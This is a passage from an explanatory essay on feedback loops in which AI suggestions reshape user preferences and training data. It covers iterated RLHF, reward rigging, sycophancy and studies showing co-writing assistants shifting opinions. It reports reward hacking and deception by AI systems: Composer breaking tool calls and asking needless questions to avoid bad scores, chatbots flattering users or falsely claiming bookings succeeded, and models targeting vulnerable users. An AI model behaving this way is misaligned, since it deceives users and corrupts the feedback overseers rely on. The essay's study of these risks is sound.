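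Mendler-Dünner and colleagues then identify three situations in which the log is enough, provided that it records the predictions.

- The system adds some randomness to its predictions, so people with the same features see different ones. This requires the fewest assumptions, but it only reveals the effect of predictions that had some chance of appearing.
- The predictions follow a more complicated pattern than people's own values do. Suppose viewers' own values rise in a straight line with the amount of comedy in a film, while the system's suggestions follow a curve. Any bend in the answers must then come from the suggestions. If the answers bend 40% as much as the suggestions, k is 0.4.
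- The predictions come in steps. A system that rounds to the nearest half-star would show 3.5 for a film it scores at 3.74 and 4 for one it scores at 3.76. Viewers should like the two films almost equally, so if their answers jump by 0.2, k is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.

The methods without randomness assume that a person's features and the prediction have separate effects that add together. Without this assumption, a jump at a rounding step shows the prediction's effect only for films whose predictions are close to that step. The method that relies on curves also fails if people's tastes have the same kind of curve as the suggestions.

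Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these ideas on real census data on income. They simulated an effect of predictions on income, then trained a second model on both the features and the original predictions. When the original predictions were a fixed linear function of the features, adding them as an input made the second model worse, because it attributed all the variation to the predictions. When the predictions were noisy, nonlinear or rounded, the second model did as well as one trained on data from the new version. A small amount of noise was enough, though the model had 200,000 training examples. Because the effect was simulated, the experiment shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not how often they hold for people.

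Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that predictions change outcomes but not people's features, and that one person's prediction doesn't affect anyone else. If last month's suggestions changed a viewer's taste, that would violate the first assumption, and a log of single answers would miss part of the effect.

A team can also estimate how data respond to the model by deploying slightly altered versions alongside the main one, as Li, Li and colleagues (2025) do in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*. They use the estimate to calculate how sampling error builds up over rounds of retraining. In the film example with k at 0.4, each round passes 40% of its error to the next, so the variance of the error ends up only 19% higher than after a single round. With k at 0.9, it would end up more than five times as high as after a single round.

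### Retraining a reward model

Companies that train language models on human feedback often repeat the process. They collect people's preferences between the current model's outputs, train a reward model on those preferences, adjust the language model to score well, and then collect preferences between its new outputs. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes this as a case of performative prediction. The reward model is θ, and D(θ) contains the outputs of a language model trained to score well on it. A reward model would be stable if it stayed the same when retrained on preferences between the outputs of a language model optimised to exploit it as fully as possible.

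Wolf and colleagues explain that the convergence theorem generally doesn't apply because the data are too sensitive, since a small change in the reward model can produce a large change in the language model that scores best. Suppose a reward model scores a formal draft 0.001 higher than an informal one. Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original language model, and the ideal result multiplies the original odds of a formal draft by e^(difference in reward / strength of the penalty). Wolf and colleagues used a penalty strength of 0.0001, so the odds are multiplied by e^10, or about 22,000. If the next reward model scores the informal draft 0.001 higher, the ideal language model switches almost entirely to informal drafts. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the same two reward models would barely change the odds. Real training stops short of this ideal, but the example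 shows how the strength of the penalty controls the sensitivity.

Retraining still helped in their experiments, despite the lack of a guarantee. They ran four rounds with a language model of 410 million parameters and reward models of 70 or 160 million, all tiny by current standards. A larger reward model replaced human judges. After one round, language models that had moved far from the original scored well with the smaller reward model but badly with the larger one. The gap narrowed over the rounds, with little improvement after the third. Training each new reward model on the preferences from every round worked best, which agrees with what Khorsandi and colleagues proved about older data. Starting each round from the original language model was most reliable, because a model that had learned to exploit its reward model was hard to repair.

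These results cover only half of the loop, because the outputs changed from round to round but the judge's preferences were fixed, and no suggestion could anchor or persuade it. The experiments therefore show that retraining can correct a reward model when the answers are sound, which they are not in the case of Ruth's mail.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining can go wrong even when the answers are sound. Each output earns a score now and also becomes training data that changes the next reward model, but standard training takes account only of the score. They show that the language model can then settle into low-quality outputs that the reward model overrates, and that retraining on those outputs can reinforce the error. They call this alignment collapse. They propose a penalty based on how much an output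 would change the reward model, which prevented the collapse in small simulations and with Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model.

The two papers conflict less than they appear to. In the small networks that Gauthier and colleagues tested, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. Wolf and colleagues likewise found that larger reward models did better. More rounds of data can correct a reward model only if it can represent what people want.

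### When the output and the taste change together

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, study a loop in which both sides change. In each round a model generates several outputs and users keep the ones they prefer. The next model trains on what they kept, sometimes mixed with a fixed set of reference data from outside the loop. Users choose by the same kind of logistic rule as in Ruth's response model. Their preferences then move towards the model's average output:

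new preference = (1 − r) × old preference + r × average output

This is the same rule as for the drifting film viewer, for whom r was 0.1.

If all the training data come from users' selections, small advantages build up. Suppose an assistant writes equal numbers of formal and informal drafts, and users are 1.5 times as likely to keep a formal one. With many drafts to choose from, the odds of a formal draft are 1.5 to 1 after one round of retraining and 2.25 to 1 after two. After ten rounds they are 58 to 1, so 98% of drafts are formal. Wei and colleagues show that the model can end up producing only one output, which could be any output, with users' preferences matching it. They call this lock-in.

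Their proof that the loop will end this way covers a narrower case than this example suggests. It assumes that one output already dominates and that users' preferences are close to that output. If the possible outputs have nothing in common, the leading one must start with more than 87.5% of the total.

The experiments started further from lock-in. In one, an image generator initially produced ten kinds of picture in roughly equal numbers, and simulated users who preferred airplanes selected among its images. After 20 rounds of training only on the selected images, over 95% of the pictures were airplanes. When the users preferred cats, the model shifted to producing more cats instead.

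These runs are good evidence that repeated selection narrows what a model produces, but they provide little evidence about the effect of changes in users' preferences. The simulated users initially preferred only airplanes, and the selection rule made them about 148 times as likely to keep an airplane as anything else. Their preferences moved only 1% of the way to the average output each round. When Wei and colleagues varied that rate, the lock-in remained much the same, and earlier work had found similar amplification with fixed preferences.

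Reference data can prevent lock-in. Wei and colleagues proved that with enough reference data, the loop has a single equilibrium, which it reaches from any starting point. In the experiment, 90% of each round's training data came from a set with equal numbers of all ten kinds of picture, and the outputs stayed close to equal whether users began by preferring airplanes or cats. This is partly arithmetic, since if nine-tenths of the training data is evenly split and the model reproduces that data faithfully, airplanes must make up between 9% and 19% of its outputs.

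The proof requires far more reference data than the experiment used. Even if users chose almost at random, more than five-sixths of the training data would have to be reference data. With preferences as strong as those in the experiment, only about one image in ten billion could be user-selected. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their formula assumes the worst case, and a further experiment suggests that much less reference data can be enough. When reference data made up only a third of the total but was chosen to favour frogs, horses, ships and trucks, each of those four kinds stayed above a target of 8%. When an evenly split reference set made up half the total, all four missed the target.

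For a mail assistant, the natural reference data would be replies that people wrote without a draft from the assistant, but the date of each reply would matter. If a year of formal drafts has made Ruth more formal, even the latest replies she wrote without a draft will reflect that change, unlike those from before she had the assistant.

In the example of the drifting film viewer, whoever chooses the reference data would decide what the viewer eventually wants. Suppose half of what the system learns from in each round is the viewer's original rating of 3. The suggestion and the viewer's taste then both return to 3. If the designer instead used a reference rating of 2, both would end at 2, because under this drift rule the viewer keeps no attachment to their original taste.

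That conclusion depends on the drift rule, which Wei and colleagues assumed rather than tested. They cite experiments in which AI writing assistants shifted people's opinions, but those experiments don't show that preferences move in proportion to the distance, always towards the average output, and without limit. In the experiments on image generators, the users were simulations that followed the rule, so the results show what it implies but couldn't have contradicted it. The main model also gives all users one shared preference, though Wei and colleagues discuss extensions in which responses level off or groups have different preferences.

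*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) reviews several other rules that researchers have proposed. These include models based on psychology and a model of "biased assimilation", in which people move towards recommendations that agree with their views and reject those that don't. The choice of rule can reverse the direction in which a person's values change. Suppose the film viewer closes a tenth of the gap when a suggestion is within half a star of their own value, but widens the gap by a tenth when it is further off. The first suggestion of 4 then lowers their own value to 2.9, and the viewer and the system eventually meet at 2.97 instead of 3.14.

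Lankireddy and colleagues analyse a recommender that treats people's tastes as fixed when they actually shift towards what it recommends. Under certain conditions, it still learns what people like. But how much it explores affects what they come to like, and recommenders that mostly repeat what has worked so far can polarise their users. These results are theoretical and assume that tastes shift in this way.

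To test a drift rule, researchers would need to show people randomly chosen suggestions over many weeks and record their unprompted choices before, during and after. If people's preferences followed the rule that Wei and colleagues assume, doubling the distance between a suggestion and someone's taste would double the shift in that taste. Under biased assimilation, a distant enough suggestion would push people's tastes away from it.

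## When the system gains by steering the answers

The film viewer's taste drifted from 3 stars to 3.14 because the first suggestion happened to be too high. Retraining fitted the next suggestion to the latest rating, so the system wasn't rewarded for changing the viewer's taste. That changes when engineers train a system by trial and error and score it on people's reactions. If an assistant earns a point whenever Ruth accepts a draft, anything that makes her more likely to accept can earn it more points, including changing what she wants.

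Suppose a new version of the system raises the share of drafts a user accepts from 60% to 80%. The new drafts may be better, or they may just be longer and more tedious to replace. The reward is the same either way, so training leads the system to produce more drafts like them.

### Accidental influence and rewarded influence

A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call the incentive to drive readers away "present" if doing so would improve the score. It is "revealed" if the recommender would learn to do so through training, given enough data and capacity, and "hidden" if not. A recommender may still drive readers away by accident when the incentive is hidden, but training won't make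 it better at doing so.

A change of training method can reveal a hidden incentive. In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a program guesses two random numbers each round. Both average zero, so the most accurate guess is 0 for each. But if the program guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly 0 in the next round. If each number has a variance of 1, always guessing 0 gives an average squared error of 2 per round, while guessing just over 0.5 for the second number gives about 1.25. Ordinary training reduces error in the current round, and the program settled on guessing 0 for both. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains several copies of the program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The program could then learn to guess high, because copies that did so had lower error in later rounds.

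A company that tries several versions of an assistant on its users and keeps the one with the highest acceptance rate makes a similar selection. Even if the company trains each version without regard to that version's lasting effects on Ruth, choosing by acceptance rate may reward those effects.

### Choosing which answer to get

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its goal while acting on what it has learned so far. Its example is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10 and becoming a doctor earns 1, because banking is the easier goal to satisfy. The child can ask one parent, and knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor".

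An agent that maximises its final reward asks the mother, because that earns it 10 rather than 1. It already knew what she would say, so it learns nothing from her answer, and it has set its own goal by choosing whom to ask.

Now suppose the agent loses a point for asking the mother, whichever career follows. It still asks her, since 9 is more than 1. Yet asking the father would have scored higher by both the banker's reward function (10 instead of 9) and the doctor's (1 instead of 0). The agent accepts a certain loss under both reward functions so that it can choose between them.

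A mail assistant could do the same with timing. If it asks Ruth on Monday morning how she wants her mail handled, she says every reply needs care. On Friday evening she says anything polite will do. If the assistant scores better against the easier standard, it gains by asking on Friday.

Armstrong and colleagues define a learning process as a rule that turns everything the agent has done and observed into probabilities for different reward functions. They then define two properties of such a process.

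- The process is riggable if the agent's choice of actions changes the reward function it should expect, on average, to end up with.
- It is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world, which the agent's actions can reveal but not alter. Otherwise it is influenceable.

The child's process is riggable because asking the mother guarantees one career and asking the father guarantees the other. If the child knew only that the parents agreed, the process would be uninfluenceable, since either parent would reveal the same fact.

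A process can also be influenceable without being riggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if it wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The chance that the reward is for a white victory is 50% whether it swaps or not, so the process isn't riggable. But the agent will swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

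Armstrong and colleagues proved that every uninfluenceable learning process is unriggable, and that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a loss that is certain by every standard it might learn. If a process is riggable, some reassignment of its reward functions would make the best strategy accept such a loss. They also proved a partial converse of the first result, that for any unriggable process, an uninfluenceable one leads to the same best behaviour, provided the set of possible worlds is large enough.

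The converse is less reassuring than it sounds, because the equivalent process may assign strange goals. If the parents' answers are independent and each is equally likely to be "banker" or "doctor", the child's process is unriggable. But in the paper's equivalent version, when both parents would say "banker", the right goal is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's, which neither parent would have recommended.

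They then trained agents on a small grid, with money in one square, a stethoscope in another and a parent on either side. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1. They compared a standard agent, which adopts the answer of the first parent it reaches, with one whose goal is whatever the mother would say if asked. The table shows both agents' scores, measured by the mother's answer.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its reward by its own count | Its reward by the mother's answer | The other agent's reward |
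|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walks to the mother, then to the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second row, the standard agent does best by not learning. Until it asks, it gives each career a probability of one half, so the money is worth 5 to it. An answer would reduce that value to zero.

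### An answer the system can't choose

An uninfluenceable process needs an answer that is already fixed, or at least one that the system can't affect. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an envelope. If an agent is told to maximise the reward function that someone wrote and put in the envelope an hour ago, it can learn what the function is but can't change what was written. If the instruction refers to whatever will be in the envelope an hour from now, the agent can write its own function. In a third version, which they propose, the goal is what someone would have written if the agent had never been switched on. The agent can still tamper with the envelope, but it learns nothing by doing so about what would otherwise have been there.

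For Ruth, the third version is the reply she would have written if she had never had the assistant. Nobody can observe that reply. Withholding drafts on random occasions approximates it, but can't undo the effect of earlier drafts. A random group of people who never get the assistant would show only what users like Ruth want on average.

Learning from human feedback is attractive because nobody can write down a good reward function in advance, and a person who watches the system can fix mistakes as they appear. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable", since the system's behaviour affects which corrections people make. To avoid this, designers must settle a great deal in advance, including exactly what counts as asking and who counts as the person to ask. An uninfluenceable process therefore gives up some of the flexibility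 that made human feedback useful.

The agent in these proofs has a model of how it learns and uses that model to plan. Commercial systems can develop the same behaviour without planning, because training that scores their outputs can reinforce the behaviour after it first occurs by chance.

### What Composer learned

Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, much as it trains Tab. Composer edits files and runs commands at a programmer's request, and Cursor can turn users' reactions into a new version about every five hours. In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) described two ways Composer had learned to avoid bad scores.

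Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file. Cursor's engineers originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to produce a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, so the failure never counted against it. A discarded example effectively earned a reward of 0, so under the reward from the Tab illustration, breaking the call would earn more on average than attempting the task whenever the chance of success was below 25%. Unlike Tab's deliberate zero for showing nothing, Composer's was unintended, and the engineers removed it by counting broken calls as failures.

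Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that asking never became a worse choice. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if the engineers hadn't changed the reward.

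Neither trick changed what programmers wanted. Both controlled which reactions Cursor could collect, like the agent on the grid that asked neither parent.

In A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions, this kind of training made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Responses also arrived 10.3% sooner. These are modest improvements in things programmers care about. But if the first figure is based on the percentage of Composer's edits that stayed in the code, putting off the riskiest edits would also raise it.

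### Whether users expose the tricks

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to go unnoticed when a model trains on real users. A simulation only records a higher score, while people trying to get work done are less tolerant, so their reactions in effect report each trick as a bug. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

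The last point is true by definition, but it doesn't help, because both tricks exploited gaps between the reward and what users wanted. Users' reactions had been rewarding the unnecessary questions, which Cursor says its engineers caught "through monitoring".

In a more direct test at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chat model partly to earn "Love" reactions, hearts that users can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. As *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes, the team trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with scores for helpfulness and safety. They then compared three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts each.

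| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users whose messages were unclear. Han and colleagues noticed this when they read the replies. The heart counts didn't show the problem because the version with the most goodbyes also received the most hearts.

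The goodbyes probably explain little of the increase. Even if saying "bye" doubled a reply's chance of a heart, the additional goodbyes would raise the total by only about 2%. Most of the 28% increase must have come from something else, such as the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues observed. Some users may have been better off with a cheerful chatbot, but the hearts don't measure that. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where users can't discover a bad reply by running a program and seeing it fail.

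A more public failure came on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

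In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes that these and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change looked beneficial when tested alone, so OpenAI's account doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

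Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy, looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI trusted the users over the testers, and later called this the wrong decision.

This episode partly supports Cursor's argument. OpenAI recognised the problem within days of the full release, and user feedback was among the signals it was monitoring. But users' ratings in the A/B test had favoured the new version. Users may reveal a trick through complaints, if someone reads them, even when they rate the responses that use it highly.

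Whether users' reactions expose steering also depends on whether users notice the harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. The model flagged interactions that could distort the user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over a moral judgement or a personal decision. Users gave these a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was well below average when there were signs that users had acted on Claude's words and regretted it, for example by sending a message that no longer felt like their own. But it was above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief.

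These data don't show how the same users would have rated a different reply, and people who leave ratings may not be typical. Severe cases also occurred in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary conversations. Still, the contrast between regret and false belief is what we would expect if people penalise only the harm they recognise. Programmers usually find out when code doesn't run, so Cursor's argument is stronger for Composer than for a companion or an adviser.

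### How training amplifies a liking for agreement

The rule for ideal training that let a tiny difference in reward make formal drafts dominate also applies to agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use it to work out when training makes a model more sycophantic. Let r be an answer's reward and β the inverse of the penalty for moving away from the original model. When a user states a false belief,

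new odds of agreeing = old odds × (average of e^(βr) over agreeing answers) / (average of e^(βr) over correcting answers)

Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and every answer that agrees has a reward one point higher than every answer that corrects the belief. With β at 1, training raises the odds of agreement by a factor of 2.7, and the model agrees 54% of the time. With β at 2, it agrees 76% of the time. If the corrections had the higher reward, the same training would reduce agreement.

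Shapira and colleagues used publicly available reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many factual questions. Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on about 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the rest. The problem is therefore common, but correcting answers scored higher on most questions.

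They also conjecture, but haven't tested, that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, since someone whose prompt contains a mistake will prefer to see it confirmed. If they are right, acceptance data are especially vulnerable, because Ruth always judges replies to her own mail.

Their remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that keeps agreement at its original level is the logarithm of the ratio in the formula, divided by β. In the example, that is one point, which exactly cancels the advantage. The remedy requires a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build because agreement can be implicit, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's errors during training. It also requires knowing that the belief is false, so it doesn't apply if Ruth leans towards saying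 yes to a colleague, because that leaning is neither true nor false.

### Learning whom to influence

Even if most people give sensible feedback, a system may learn to behave differently with the few who don't. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the user asked for a booking and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

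In another setting, simulated users described harmful urges, such as a temptation to take drugs. Some rewarded the model for encouraging the urge, and the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from the conversation and encourage their urges, while it gave the others sound advice.

A system can raise its average score by targeting the users who dislike sound advice. Suppose an answer scores 1 if the user likes it and −1 if the user dislikes it. If 98% of users like sound advice and 2% dislike it, giving it to everyone scores 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 on average, while telling the two groups apart and giving each the answers it likes scores 1. The gain is small, but targeting doesn't lower the score from the 98%. The change can be hard to see in averages, and Williams and colleagues' models often did no worse on standard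 tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

Two obvious safeguards had mixed results. Mixing in safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but improved scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, the trained model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

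The researchers wrote the prompts that made simulated users reward harmful answers, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward them. It does show that a model can learn through training to identify such people if they exist, even when they are rare.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) later studied more ordinary audiences. Two small models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, and were trained on the versions that simulated audiences preferred. The audiences couldn't check the claims because they saw only the messages, not the product descriptions or news articles behind them. After training, harmful content was more frequent in 18 of 20 comparisons across two models, two training methods and five kinds of harmful content.

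Some of the relative increases are large, but most of the rates stayed low. The largest, 189%, was for one model's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The other model's posts contained less disinformation after training. El and Zou also asked real people to compare sales pitches that one model wrote before and after training, and people preferred the later pitch 56.2% of the time. But misrepresentation in that model's pitches had risen only from 2.3% to 2.6%, too little to explain the preference. The model mostly learned legitimate ways to sell, along with a few false claims.

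### Separating the learner from the system that suggests

One remedy is to separate inferring what people want from choosing what to suggest. A team building an email assistant could train a reward model only on replies people wrote without a draft and on reactions to randomly chosen drafts. The team would then keep that model fixed while training the assistant, so the assistant's drafts could no longer change how they are scored.

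The assistant can still exploit the reward model's mistakes, as Meta's chatbot did with goodbyes. The team will eventually need to update the reward model, and by then the assistant may have changed the people who supply the new answers. If the team chose between finished versions by acceptance rate, that would also restore the incentive that the separation removed.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove that incentive by moving each learner to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that it couldn't benefit from its earlier changes. For an assistant, this would mean moving each version between groups of users. The method worked in their simple tests but not in their simulation of a news recommender. Even where it works, it removes only the reward for influencing people, so the versions may still influence them by accident.

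### Penalising the shifts a system would cause

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) address a recommender's influence on users' preferences, whether or not training rewards that influence. They use logs of what users saw and chose to train a model that estimates each user's preferences and predicts how those preferences would change under a new recommender. A designer can then examine the predicted changes before anyone uses the new system.

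To decide which changes are suspicious, Carroll and colleagues compare the predicted preferences with "safe shifts", which are changes they are willing to trust. They use two: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would develop if the recommender showed random items, which they treat as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. Suppose a viewer now gets 8 points of enjoyment from the horror films the system shows, but would have got only 3 with the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. The distance from that safe shift is 5. Training penalises this distance by rewarding recommendations that score well by the predicted preferences and both safe shifts.

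The researchers tested the method on simulated users whose tastes shifted to suit the content they expected to see. The table compares recommenders trained to maximise engagement over a whole series of recommendations.

| | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
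| With the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, users enjoyed what they chose, but with their original tastes they would have slightly disliked it. The higher total in the second row is unsurprising, since that recommender was trained to maximise it. The 30% loss of engagement is more informative. Carroll and colleagues call it slight, but a company might be unwilling to accept it.

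Those results assume perfect knowledge of how users' tastes change. When the recommender trained on a learned model of users instead, the penalty still raised the true total, from 3.36 to 15.52. The learned model ranked the two recommenders correctly but underestimated the harm from the unpenalised one, estimating its total at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. A recommender trained on an imperfect model of people can exploit the model's errors, as it can with a reward model.

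The method also needs a response model. Carroll and colleagues assumed one and found that their estimates held up reasonably well when it was somewhat wrong. But their simulated users faced no defaults or anchors. If Ruth accepts a formal draft because replacing it is tedious, a model that ignores this will infer that she prefers formality, and may detect a shift in her preferences that never happened.

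Random recommendations are also a questionable baseline. They still expose people to things they wouldn't have chosen, and a mail assistant that drafted random replies would be a poor guide to how Ruth would have changed without the assistant. Her initial preferences are easier to define, but using them as the baseline penalises every change, including those she would welcome. The student's discovery from a suggested flat that distance mattered would count as a departure from the safe shift, and so would a change in someone the system had worn down.

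## Deciding which preferences count once suggestions have changed them

Correcting acceptance data requires a standard for which answer is right. Designers who subtract an anchor's effect or withhold a draft are treating the answer Ruth would give without a suggestion as the right one. That is reasonable if the suggestion only distorted her answer, but less so if it taught her something or changed what she wants. In those cases, the designer has to decide which of Ruth's preferences the system should serve.

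### Four kinds of change

Suppose the assistant has drafted formal replies for a year, and Ruth now sends far more formal emails than she used to. At least four explanations are possible.

- Her report has changed. She sends formal drafts because they are there, but she wants what she always wanted.
- A belief has changed. She now thinks clients expect formality, which may or may not be true.
- She has discovered a preference. The drafts made her notice that she never liked sounding chatty.
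- Her preference has changed. She has come to like formality for its own sake, and would not have done so without the drafts.

Three tests help tell these apart: whether the effect lasts after the drafts stop, whether it carries over to new choices (such as how she writes a letter), and whether she endorses it after learning how it came about.

| | Lasts without drafts? | Carries over to new choices? | Endorsed when she knows the cause? |
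|---|---|---|---|
| Changed report | No | No | Usually not |
| Changed belief | Until someone corrects it | Wherever the belief matters | Only if the belief is true |
| Discovered preference | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changed preference | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |

Correcting a belief is also a more direct way to test whether it caused the change in preference. If Ruth learns that her clients don't care about formality and goes back to writing casually, her taste hadn't changed.

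A discovered preference is hardest to distinguish from a changed one that the user endorses, because both give the same result on all three tests. A company could help separate them by randomly assigning similar users to receive formal or informal drafts for a year, then checking how they write without drafts. If both groups end up more formal, they probably discovered that they prefer formal writing. If each group ends up liking the style it saw, the drafts probably created that preference. This isn't conclusive, because someone who would enjoy either style might discover a liking for whichever one they see.

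A suggestion can have a lasting effect without changing anyone's preferences. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified images of tissue in a simulated medical diagnosis, with biased recommendations from a fictitious AI. People who had worked with the recommendations later made the same kind of error without them. The images had correct answers, so the lasting change was in people's beliefs or habits.

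Earlier suggestions can also affect the answers people give before they see a new one. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. They switched on about 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed. Over 300 such trials, the judgements they made before seeing the AI's answer became more biased. Asking Ruth for her answer first therefore keeps today's draft from influencing it, but the drafts she saw last month may still affect it.

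### Evidence that suggestions move opinions

The best-known experiment on this is by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest saw suggestions from GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's. The researchers gave it hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

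Other people then labelled the opinion in each sentence. Participants who wrote alone argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and that it is bad in 38%. Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as this group to argue that it is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

The assistant could have changed what people wrote without changing their preferences, since accepting a suggested sentence is easier than writing one. On a scale from −1 to 1, it shifted the posts by 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds, and by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. Convenience therefore probably explains part of the shift, though people chose how long to take, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

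But opinions also shifted in a survey that people took afterwards without an assistant. Of those who had written alone, 35% said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. Both assistants shifted answers by about 0.2 standard deviations, conventionally a small effect.

Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the task to ask participants what they had thought before it, because people asked beforehand might have felt committed to their answers. The assistants had shifted these recalled opinions too, by 0.14 standard deviations. With about 500 people in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. People may have remembered their old opinions as closer to their new ones than they really were. If so, a company can't find out what Ruth used to want by asking her now, and needs a record from the time.

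A later study did record opinions in advance. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports on two experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on the 2023 study. In one experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about a topic such as the death penalty or fracking. Those who wrote with a one-sided assistant moved towards its position, while those who wrote alone didn't move.

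In the other experiment, 1,485 participants wrote about standardised tests. The assistant shifted their opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, and the shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of its words. Participants who instead read the AI's arguments as a list before writing shifted less. New information therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole effect, although people may pay less attention to a list than to text that keeps appearing as they type.

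One possible explanation is that people infer their opinions partly from what they have written, so changing what they report could also change what they prefer. For example, Ruth sends formal replies because they are easy to send, and later concludes from her own emails that she is a formal person. This doesn't explain the shift among people who accepted no suggestions. *Reactive Writers* may explain it by proposing that writers stop retrieving ideas from memory and start evaluating and developing the AI's ideas.

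These experiments are good evidence that one-sided suggestions can change people's opinions as well as what they write. They are weaker evidence of changed preferences. The researchers measured only short-term effects, so nobody knows whether the new opinions lasted for weeks. Opinions about fracking or social media also mix beliefs about the facts with values. And the researchers made the assistants one-sided on purpose, so the results don't show what a typical product does.

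### What people say when they know

In the experiment with 1,097 people, the researchers warned some participants in advance that the suggestions would be biased and told others afterwards. Neither reduced the shift, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

People knew about the bias and kept the new opinion anyway, but this doesn't show that they endorsed the change. Most participants denied that the assistant had influenced them at all, and someone who doesn't believe their opinion has changed can't endorse or reject the change.

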